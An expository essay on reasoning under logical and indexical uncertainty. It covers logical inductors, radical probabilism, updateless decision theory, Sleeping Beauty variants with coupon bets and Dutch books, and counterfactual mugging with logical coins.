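Suppose the market prices "this digit of pi is even" at 45 cents and "this digit is odd" at 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 85 cents. Once the list includes the statement that exactly one of the two sentences is true, the pair is worth $1 under every remaining assignment. The trader gains 15 cents without knowing anything about the digit. If the market made the same mistake with one digit after another, the trader's gains would have no limit. In a logical inductor, the two prices must therefore approach a total of $1.

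Prices can also move long before a proof arrives. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and the only way to check input n is to run the program until day 10^n. Let φ_n be the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If the market prices φ_n at 50 cents on day n, a trader can do the following.

| Share | Day of purchase | Price | Day of proof | Gain |
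|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_1 | 1 | $0.50 | 10 | $0.50 |
| φ_10 | 10 | $0.50 | 10^10 | $0.50 |

The trader then spends 50 cents on the next sentence in the series, and keeps doing this forever. It never has more than one share outstanding, but its total gain has no upper limit. Preventing this requires the price of φ_n on day n to approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof doesn't arrive until day 10^n.

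*Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion for any deductive process. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, limits how much each can lose, and finds prices at which the combined trader makes almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders change continuously with prices.

### What a logical inductor learns

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of S kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Convergence holds for any computable order of proofs, so a selective prover can't make a logical inductor's credences swing forever. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms cannot decide.

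The market's prices for claims about distant digits of pi come to match the right frequencies. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. Then the price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If parity is just as hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is even" approaches 50 cents. These are trends over a whole series of sentences, so they don't guarantee any particular price on any particular day for φ, the claim that the 10^100th digit is even.

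A logical inductor's prices may also look badly wrong in the meantime. In one example from *Logical Induction*, sentences come in blocks, each ten times longer than the last, and every sentence in a block restates the parity of the same hard digit. A price of 50 cents is right for each new sentence, but at some point a billion sentences in a row may turn out true. The frequency of true sentences in this sequence never converges. In sequences where it does, the average price converges to the same value.

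A logical inductor also learns about its own prices. It comes to give high prices to true descriptions of any pattern in them that can be written down efficiently, and low prices to false ones. Using Gödel's methods, one can write a sentence that is true exactly when the market prices it below 80 cents on day n. Traders should therefore buy it when its price is below 80 cents and sell it otherwise. As n grows, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

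Today's price also provably approaches the market's current expectation of the price on a later day. Van Horn's Beauty, who uses FNC and sees random bits, can predict that her credence in heads will fall. A logical inductor eventually avoids predictable shifts of this kind in its prices for logical sentences.

### Conditioning a logical inductor

Conditional credences still exist in this framework. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices may not follow the logic of "and". For example, if the market prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12.

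*Logical Induction* proves that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. One can even start without any arithmetic and condition on more of the axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. All the theorems above hold for the resulting prices if the enlarged set of axioms is consistent.

Market prices need not update by conditioning on ψ. When ψ joins the list of proved sentences, tomorrow's price for φ can differ from today's price for φ given ψ, because traders have also had another day to compute. The difference disappears in the limit if ψ is a theorem, because the price of ψ approaches 1. If ψ is refutable, the conditional prices are not guaranteed to be sensible.

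### Adding a camera

So far, the market has learned only from proofs. *Logical Induction* suggests that the basic sentences could describe bits in a webcam image instead of mathematics, or that some could describe each, which would let the market learn about both at once. The paper leaves the details to later work. Its definition of a deductive process requires a computable list, and a camera's record may not be computable. The paper also says one could add a random bit to the market each day, but does not work this out.

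Suppose a robot that reasons this way sees "even" on its calculator's screen, and its designers make it add φ to the list. The list only grows, so the robot can't remove φ later. If the robot misread the digit and it is really odd, the theorem-prover will eventually add "not φ". No assignment of "true" and "false" fits both sentences, so the traders' shares can no longer be valued. From then on no trader can exploit the market, so any prices satisfy the criterion and nothing constrains the robot's credences.

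If the robot instead adds "bit 540 of my camera's record is 1", it can still discover that the calculator was wrong. Traders can check the calculator's past answers against the theorem-prover's later results. If the calculator has been right 99% of the time, they should push the price of φ towards 99 cents. Adding φ alone would also discard information about how a helper selected it.

The camera sentence still has to be reliable. Schwarz points out that the standard account of conditioning assumes that an agent updates on E exactly when E is true. Adding E to the list requires the same sensitivity to whether E is true. A robot may come close to this for the contents of its own record, but not for a distant digit of pi.

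The word "my" also causes a problem when agents share observations. Suppose two robots each use "bit 540 is 1" to describe their own camera's recording. If they pool their lists, one may contribute this sentence and the other its negation, making the shared list contradictory. They could avoid this by writing "bit 540 of robot two's camera is 1", but only if each knows its own number.

### "My credence on day 540"

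Let M be a particular logical induction program. The sentence "M prices φ above 70 cents on day 540" is absolute. It is about a program and a number, so if it is true, it is true in every world, like a fact about a digit of pi. The theorems about self-knowledge concern sentences of this kind.

"My credence in φ is now above 0.7" is indexical. To infer it from the absolute sentence "M's credence in φ on day 540 is above 0.7", the agent must know that it is running M and that it has reached day 540. The algorithm receives the day number as an input, so it never has to work out what day it is. But the claim that a particular machine is running M is a physical hypothesis. If a cosmic ray alters the machine's memory, its credences may no longer match M's, although everything it has proved about M remains true.

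The agent also can't work out where or when it is from the number of the day. Suppose Beauty is M, and the experimenters restore her from the same backup before each waking. She runs day 540 on Monday and, if the coin lands tails, again on Tuesday. She may know every price that M sets on day 540 and still not know whether it is Monday. Logical induction handles her uncertainty about M but has no rule for dividing her credence between the two wakings.

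### Facts that depend on what one believes

Garrabrant gives a different reason to doubt that all learning should be Bayesian. He sorts facts by how they relate to the agent. Some affect the agent's reasoning, and to that extent the agent observes them. Others depend on the agent's beliefs or choices. The rest neither affect the agent nor depend on it. A standard argument for Bayesian probability is that anyone who departs from it could have predicted better however the facts turned out. Garrabrant objects that this argument assumes the agent's credences do not change the facts.

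Take the sentence "you give this sentence a credence below 1/2", and measure error by the square of the distance between the credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). At a credence of 0.49, the sentence is true and the error is about 0.26. At 0.5, it is false and the error is 0.25, the lowest possible. But if you know that your credence is 1/2, you know that the sentence is false, so the ordinary rules require a credence of 0, which would make the sentence true.

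Garrabrant suggests that logical inductors may not seem entirely Bayesian because they can consider sentences whose truth depends on an agent's credence in them. His argument does not apply to most of mathematics, where the trouble comes from the limits of computation. Nobody's credence affects the digits of pi, for example. His point matters more for an embedded agent's beliefs about its own actions, or about other agents that predict it.

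### Radical probabilism

*Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) connects logical induction with a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey developed for other reasons. Jeffrey accepts that an agent's credences should obey the rules of probability at each moment. But he denies that the agent must become certain of what it observes, that its credences conditional on the observation must stay the same, or that only observations can justify a change of mind.

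Jeffrey's best-known rule drops only the requirement of certainty. If experience changes an agent's credence in E to q, its new credence in H is

P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E).

Suppose the robot's calculator is 99% reliable, but the screen is so dim that the robot is only 80% sure it shows "even". If the robot's credence in φ was 1/2, it rises to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794.

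In another method, virtual evidence, the robot judges only how strongly the experience supports φ, so it doesn't need a sentence about the screen. If it sees the screen clearly, it might judge that the experience is 99 times as likely if φ is true as if φ is false, which gives the same credence of 0.99 as conditioning on the display. The order of such experiences doesn't matter, whereas with Jeffrey's rule it can. The robot must still judge whether two such experiences are independent, and ordinary probability theory doesn't define independence for evidence that doesn't correspond to any sentence in the robot's language.

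Demski is most interested in changes of mind that an agent can't plan. For example, someone might say, "If I saw a convincing proof that P = NP, I wouldn't know what to think." The usual argument for conditioning is that a bookmaker can offer a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, to any agent that plans to update in some other way. This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows the plan. Demski answers that an agent often can't predict the result of a long calculation before finishing it, so it may have no plan for the bookmaker to exploit.

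This also answers a worry Demski raised in 2016, that an agent that foresees it will not learn by conditioning may expect to do better by modifying itself to learn that way. That reasoning works only if the agent can predict how its later credences will differ from those conditioning would give. With logical coins, it may also need to choose its policy before it learns the answer.

### What still counts as irrational

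Radical probabilism still limits how an agent can change its beliefs. Demski argues that the agent's present credence should equal the credence it expects to have later, and that its credences should eventually settle down. He also thinks it should be well calibrated. If it is right 90% of the time when it says 80%, it should notice and adjust. The argument for calibration is weaker than a normal Dutch book argument, because the bookmaker risks losing money on some bets in order to profit in the long run.

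Conditioning does not guarantee that credences settle down, even without logical uncertainty. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and thinks the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever heads and tails have come up equally often, the agent's credence in each hypothesis is back at 1/2, and the next toss moves one credence to 1/3 and the other to 2/3. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so the agent's credences never settle.

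A Bayesian can reply that the agent should have included a fair coin among its hypotheses, which works for coins, but an embedded agent can't include a complete description of a world larger than itself. Demski admits that some general Bayesian prior might still guarantee convergence. Eisenstat's prior guarantees it for announced sentences by conditioning on their positions.

Another objection is that a bookmaker who can calculate more than the agent might predict its changes of mind, so we need a rule for which bookmakers count as fair. Logical induction limits traders to polynomial running time. This rule is precise, but the limit is chosen partly for convenience, and *Logical Induction* notes that one could choose a stricter limit.

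Two agents can also satisfy these standards without trusting each other. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2023) proves that when two forecasters repeatedly give probabilities for the whole infinite future, either the outcomes discredit at least one of them or their forecasts converge. He also strengthens the result along the lines of Jeffrey's philosophy. But forecasters who agree about all future observations can still disagree about the world, like robots that only see red and cannot tell C from D.

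### How long the market takes

Most theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited profit. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of φ on the day a robot has to act on it.

It is also impossible to calculate in general how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could compute deadlines by which the price of any theorem must have passed 90 cents, 99 cents and so on. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price misses a deadline. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and any other sentence would eventually miss a deadline because its price approaches a limit below $1. This procedure would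 decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is also far too slow for practical use, and a robot that urgently needs to know about φ cannot make it concentrate on φ. The paper suggests that a decision-making system might use a partly trained logical inductor to find out which other mathematical facts are relevant, but does not explain how the system would decide when to stop thinking.

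## Whether to update at all, with ordinary and logical coins

Most of the methods so far revise an agent's credences when evidence arrives. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead chooses a whole policy in advance, and an observation only determines which part of the policy it carries out. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed this approach, which became known as updateless decision theory. If it is right, Beauty may be able to decide how to act without settling whether her credence in heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

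### How an updateless agent decides

Dai's agent knows its own program and has an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. It also has a list of programs that might describe the world, a fixed weight for each, and preferences about how they run. It looks for where these world-programs call its own program with input X, and chooses the output that gives the best weighted result across the whole list. It never sets a weight to zero or rescales the others. It can ignore a world-program that never calls it with input X and does not depend on its output in any other way.

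Such an agent often acts just as if it had updated. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white. The agent states a probability of red before each draw, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red, and the next ball is also red in 4/9 of those. The best policy is therefore to say 4/9 at that point, as an agent that updated would. Updating and not updating can lead to different actions when the agent has copies that act as it does, or when its response to one observation affects situations in which it would have observed something else.

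Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the early discussion of the theory, said that under it an agent learns from observations where it is within a fixed collection of worlds, and nothing about the worlds themselves. A robot that sees red therefore leaves its weights for A and B at 1/2 each. *another attempt to explain udt* applies the same idea to Beauty. It says "You're all your copies at once," so she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday until she learns which it is.

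### Indexical weights as values

An agent that never asks which copy it is doesn't need a credence about which one it is. Garrabrant suggests that such credences become part of what the agent values. If the agent prefers a 99% chance of being a copy that receives a reward to a 1% chance, then on his reading it prefers a universe in which 99% of its copies receive the reward to one in which 1% do. The agent's uncertainty about logic is still a matter of belief.

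In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers extending this to whole worlds. The probability of a world might measure how likely I am to be in it, how real it is, or how much I care about it. He finds it arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others. Reading probability as a measure of caring is possible because decision theory only multiplies probabilities by values. Doubling the weight of a world has the same effect on an agent's choices as doubling the value of everything that happens there.

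Some preferences are easier to describe this way. Garrabrant imagines a doomsday device that destroys the Earth if a coin lands heads. Many people would rather it used a quantum coin than a logical one, because on the many-worlds interpretation the Earth then survives in half the branches, whereas a logical coin might destroy it in all of them. One reader replied that this only shows that these people's utility is not proportional to the number of surviving branches. That is fair, but on this account they still value the share of branches that survive.

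Dai found a related problem with the axiom of independence, on which expected utility theory rests. The axiom says that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he argues that this does not seem to make sense for indexical uncertainty. Suppose that two copies of a robot will each receive a map and later share what they know. A single robot would prefer a map of the north to a map of the south, but if the other copy is getting the northern map, the southern one is more useful. C can make A redundant here because both outcomes happen, whereas only one outcome of an ordinary coin flip does.

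### What Beauty should pay for a coupon

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out what Beauty should do without giving her any credence about which waking this is. At every waking, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she considers what price x she would want her later selves to accept. They cannot tell the wakings apart, so they will buy twice after tails or not at all. If she wants as much money as possible in total, her expected gain is

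1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If the experimenters settle only one purchase per experiment, the expected gain is 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x, and the limit is £1/2. Someone who answered 1/3 or 1/2 to the original question might have named these same prices, but the calculation uses only the coin's chance of 1/2.

Armstrong shows that Beauty's values can have the same effect as the terms of the bet. If she cares about the average gain of her wakings rather than the total, two gains of 1 − x count as one, and she will pay at most £1/2 even when every purchase counts. If she also averages over 100 other people, her limit rises to about £0.664. SSA gave the same credence in tails when the reference class included 100 ordinary mornings. Both results depend on who or what else is in the group, and Armstrong considers the reference-class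 problem closely analogous to this difficulty with average utilitarianism.

The robot examples show the correspondence more fully. Suppose every robot that sees red can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the world is B rather than A, or D rather than C.

| What the robots want to increase | Highest price for B | Highest price for D | Rule with the same figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all robots | £2/3 | £3/4 | SIA |
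| The average gain of all robots in the world | £2/3 | £1/2 | SSA |
| The average gain of the robots that see red | £1/2 | £1/2 | Meacham's |

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, and each is equally likely to be that one. If Beauty values only her own gains, she loses nothing when Snow White buys after heads. Her expected gain is 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x), so she would pay at most £2/3. If she also values whoever exists after heads, because that person would be psychologically identical to her, she would pay at most £1/2.

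These results depend on three principles. First, Beauty can commit herself to a later decision if she will remember the commitment and still have the same preferences. Second, the right choice does not depend on how the problem arose, so the results also apply to people who did not exist on Sunday. Third, two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs have the same right choice. Only the selfish cases need the third principle, and Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it, because causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes, and buying one coupon does not cause the other purchase.

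For agents that are not identical, Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory. An agent following it looks for a belief about how its decisions relate to another agent's, and the belief must be true if both agents hold it. "We will both choose the same" can be such a belief. The agent then maximises expected utility given that belief, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the worlds. Armstrong does not claim that the theory is ideal, and it needs a further rule for dividing the gains when the agents want different things.

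### Counting the same thing twice

The highest price Beauty will pay for a coupon can depend on her decision theory as well as her credence, so the price alone is not enough to infer her credence. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect given that she performs it. An evidential Beauty who buys a coupon expects her other self to buy one too, so if she cares about the total, she counts both purchases after tails.

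| Decision theory | Credence of 1/2 in tails | Credence of 2/3 in tails |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (counts one purchase) | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| Evidential (counts both purchases) | £0.67 | £0.80 |

On Sunday she wanted her later selves to pay up to £0.67. She can reach that figure by raising her credence in tails or by counting both purchases. If she does both, she overpays.

Rachael Briggs turned the overpayment into a Dutch book, which Anthony DiGiovanni sets out in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Here is a version in whole dollars. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 after heads and loses $14 after tails. At each waking, she can take one that loses $19 after heads and wins $6 after tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in tails and counts both bets, the waking bet seems to be worth

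1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 = 5/3,

or about $1.67. If she accepts every time, she loses $2 however the coin lands.

Paul Christiano makes the same complaint about double-counting, using the example of a calculator that is right 99% of the time. If 100 copies of a robot use it, 99 see the correct answer. A copy that sees "even" has a credence of 0.99 that the number is even. If it also counts the bets of every copy that sees "even", it counts 99 bets if the number is even and one if it is odd, so it would bet at odds of 9,801 to 1. Christiano thinks the right odds are clearly 99 to 1.

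DiGiovanni still defends updating. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, then on waking she has to choose between the options she has at that point, using the credences she has at that point. The combination of bets is a sure loss only from her perspective on Sunday, which she no longer occupies. He also finds it bizarre that her opinion about a coin should depend on which decision theory she accepts, or on whether she cares about the other waking.

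He adds that refusing to update does not reliably prevent such losses. Suppose ten people sit in separate cubicles while a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads and considers only their own winnings will expect to gain $2 and accept. But before the toss, each person had only a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting had an expected value of −$0.25. A selfish person who followed SIA would have a credence of 10/11 in tails and refuse.

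Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, likewise describes a variant in which evidential decision theorists are certain to lose money whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. DiGiovanni explains that the wakings in this variant differ in details that don't matter to the bet. Beauty's choices are still correlated, but a rule that ignores only exact duplicates no longer prevents double-counting.

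Bets therefore test a combination of credence, decision theory and values. They can show that a combination leads to a loss the agent wanted to avoid, but not which part of it to change. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, hoped to do better by choosing the prize carefully. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or if a random number generator succeeds with probability p. Her credence in heads would be the p that makes her indifferent. If eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, p is 1/3. If it is no better than eating one, then

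1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²),

which gives a p of about 0.382. If the prize is a happy planet appearing somewhere far away, Matolcsi is back at 1/3. But someone who bets on whether they live in a simulation must also say whether the planet will appear inside it. He concludes that in such cases one should ask about the particular bet or action, and he declines to choose between SIA and SSA.

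DiGiovanni would answer that a person can still wonder how the coin landed when there is nothing to buy. Learning that several credences would lead them to the same purchase does not remove that uncertainty.

 

### Sleeping Beauty with a logical coin

Suppose the researchers use the parity of the 10^100th digit of pi instead of a coin. They wake Beauty once if the digit is even, in place of heads, and twice if it is odd. Garrabrant has listed an argument that this changes the answer. With an indexical coin, such as a quantum coin on the many-worlds interpretation, all three wakings really happen and one of them follows heads, so the answer is 1/3. With a logical coin, one of the two cases is impossible, so it makes no sense to compare its wakings with the real ones, and Beauty should stay at 1/2. Garrabrant said he did not agree with every argument on his list. When a reader challenged it,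 he named the doomsday device and the reading of indexical weights as values as the reasons he found sufficient, and did not mention this argument.

SIA does not support the distinction, because it counts every waking that is possible as far as Beauty knows. She does not know the digit, so all three wakings count and her credence in "even" is 1/3. This holds even though only one case is real. The same is true of an ordinary coin in a world with a single outcome, and people who answer 1/3 do not usually make their answer depend on quantum mechanics.

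The relevance-limiting thesis treats the cases differently. It concerns possible worlds, and the digit has the same parity in all of them. If we extend it to cases that are possible as far as Beauty knows, waking rules out neither parity, and she stays at 1/2. The thesis also gives 1/2 for an ordinary coin with one outcome. But if both results of a quantum toss occur, "the coin landed heads" means "I am in the heads branch", which is indexical. The thesis restricts only how Beauty updates her beliefs in absolute sentences, so she may answer 1/3 without violating it.

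| Rule | Coin with one outcome | Quantum coin, both outcomes occur | Logical coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| SSA, counting only wakings in the experiment | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Relevance-limiting thesis | 1/2 | Not settled | 1/2 |

The SSA row assumes that the two branches have equal weight and that each waking counts equally. The argument on Garrabrant's list therefore works for someone who accepts both SSA and many worlds, but it depends on those views rather than on anything special about logic.

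A logical coin removes Elga's premise that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, because nobody can postpone a digit of pi. The digit's parity also has no chance other than 0 or 1. Lewis's answer of 2/3 after Beauty learns the day therefore looks less strange, since it no longer conflicts with a known chance. But if she gives each parity probability 1/2 on Sunday and cares about her total winnings, she still wants her later selves to pay up to £2/3 for the coupon.

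### Counterfactual mugging

In Beauty's case, an agent that updates can often match the updateless policy by choosing a suitable decision theory. This is much harder in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

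Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

Once an agent has conditioned on tails, paying is worth −$100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it still gives the heads case its original weight. Dai's post treats the puzzle as a short program that calls the agent in one case and Omega's prediction of the agent in the other. Even if the prediction is imperfect, paying is the better policy with these sums as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment.

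DiGiovanni thinks that an agent who can commit before the toss to paying should do so, but that one who first meets the problem after the coin lands tails should keep the money. To him, the case in which the coin landed heads does not exist. An updateless agent can reply that it would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays. The two disagree about whether a decision should be based on the agent's present credences or its earlier ones, and neither is mistaken about the coin.

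Now suppose Omega uses the 10^100th digit of pi, paying if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. An agent that gives each parity probability 1/2 faces the same calculation as before and would want to commit to paying. If it later sees a proof that the digit is odd, it has to hand over $100 for the sake of a case it knows to be contradictory, much as if Omega had asked for the money because 2 + 2 = 4. Some early participants in the debate concluded that a consistent agent must keep its initial credences about mathematics forever and continue to care about impossible worlds in proportion to those credences.

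Nesov resisted this conclusion. He argued that an agent who learns a digit of pi learns what the collection of worlds contains, rather than where it is in a fixed collection, so it should evaluate its whole strategy afresh. But the agent could also have foreseen that it would do so, and Nesov did not know how to balance its earlier and later evaluations. He thought that the agent probably should not pay in this case.

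A more practical reason for caution is that Omega can calculate far more than the agent, so it may have chosen a question whose answer it already knew to be odd. One reader's example uses the run of six nines that begins at the 762nd decimal place of pi. Omega rolls a die to pick one of these digits, which looks random to anyone who does not know about the run, but the result is always odd. If Omega chose the question in this way, a policy of paying can only lose $100. With the sums above, the policy is still worth adopting unless the agent is more than about 98% sure of such a trick. This problem of selected evidence is not specific to logical coins, since Omega could also look at an ordinary coin before deciding whether to make the offer.

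### A display in another situation

Nesov devised a case that separates learning about arithmetic from learning which situation one is in. You are taking a test that asks whether Q, a formula too complicated for you to work out, is even. Your calculator is right 99% of the time, and its errors are random. It shows "even", so you write "even". Omega then asks which answer it should write on the test sheet in the situation where the same calculator, given the same formula, showed "odd", and it will write whatever you choose. Should you choose "even"?

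You are 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in both situations, which suggests answering "even". An updateless agent chooses "odd". It asks which answer is most often right in situations where the display shows "odd", and takes its own display as evidence only that it is not in one of them. The table gives the value of each answer, counting a correct sheet as 1. The first two rows multiply that value by the chance that the calculator would show "odd", which is 0.01 if Q is even and 0.99 if Q is odd.

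| How you evaluate the other sheet | Writing "even" | Writing "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 1/2 that Q is even, weighted by the chance of the display | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Credence of 0.99 that Q is even, weighted by the chance of the display | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Credence of 0.99 that Q is even, with no weighting | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The tie in the middle row has the same explanation as the case of two calculators that disagree. Weighting by the chance of an "odd" display has the same effect as treating that display as evidence, and it exactly cancels the "even" you saw. The updateless agent counts only the other display, while someone who uses the last row counts only the display they saw.

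If an agent had conditioned on the statement "Q is even" rather than on its calculator's output, it would be certain that Q was even and would write "even" under either weighting.

The updateless answer doesn't depend on how reliable the methods are. Suppose your own method is wrong only once in a trillion, while in the other situation you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten. The updateless agent still has Omega write what the calculator shows. It would do the same if your method were a proof, since you could have made a mistake in the proof.

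All these approaches agree about what to write on your own sheet. An updateless agent writes "even" when it sees "even", because that policy is right 99% of the time. So the display gives it all the guidance about arithmetic it needs for an ordinary test. Nesov noted that one could describe this as knowing only how to bet, but that this description does not explain the strong sense in which a person who looks at the display comes to know the answer. It seems more natural to say that the display is evidence about Q, and that an agent may have reason to set this evidence aside when it chooses for a situation where it would have been different.

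### How long to think before choosing a policy

An updateless agent needs initial credences to choose its policy. Dai's original proposal assumes a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the consequences of each choice, and leaves open how it would work. With an ordinary coin, the agent can work out everything that follows from its hypotheses and then fix its policy before it observes anything. It can't do the same with a logical coin, because working out everything that follows would tell it how the coin landed, and it was supposed to fix its policy before learning that.

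No day is obviously the right one for the agent to fix its policy. If it does so too early, its credences may be very poor. A logical inductor's prices can be arbitrary on any finite number of days, so a policy based on the prices of day 23 might permanently commit the agent to absurd bargains. If the agent waits until its prices are sensible, it may already have learned the digit that Omega is using, in which case it will no longer want to pay.

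In the discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, one reader argued that agents who expect their later selves to update against their present wishes will make themselves updateless, so that in the long run almost nobody will update. DiGiovanni answered that such an agent should keep the credences it has when it makes the change, which reflect everything it has already learned. The reader asked why it should not go back further. A person who resolves today to keep today's credences could later decide to restore the ones they had at fifteen, on the grounds that only an accident kept them from making the resolution then. DiGiovanni replied that he is not bound by a resolution that nobody made. Another reader warned against committing too early, asking who would want their ten-year-old self to have fixed their outlook forever.

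A more recent proposal is to update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. It refuses to pay once it has worked out the result of a logical coin, but the proposal's supporter doubts that logical versions will be common and accepts the loss. If a logical version does matter, the agent might commit in advance by some other means, such as building another agent.

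A critic replied that there may be no sharp boundary between computation and observation, though he allowed that this might not matter in practice. He also said that agents who bargain may gain by committing themselves before thinking about what the others will do. If some agents do this, those that keep thinking may have to give way to them. An agent that binds itself by other means still has this problem, because it must choose that commitment before it has done most of its thinking. The supporter asked for a realistic example in which ignoring one's own calculations would help, and thought the bargaining cases showed how such a policy could do harm.

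In Nesov's test, the proposal treats two robots differently even though they have equally good evidence about Q. A robot that reads "even" on a calculator has made an observation, so it has Omega write "odd" on the other sheet. A robot that runs the same unreliable calculation on a chip inside its own head has done a computation, so it has Omega write "even". To apply the rule, a designer would have to decide which circuits count as part of the agent, but an embedded agent is made of the same kind of parts as its calculator.
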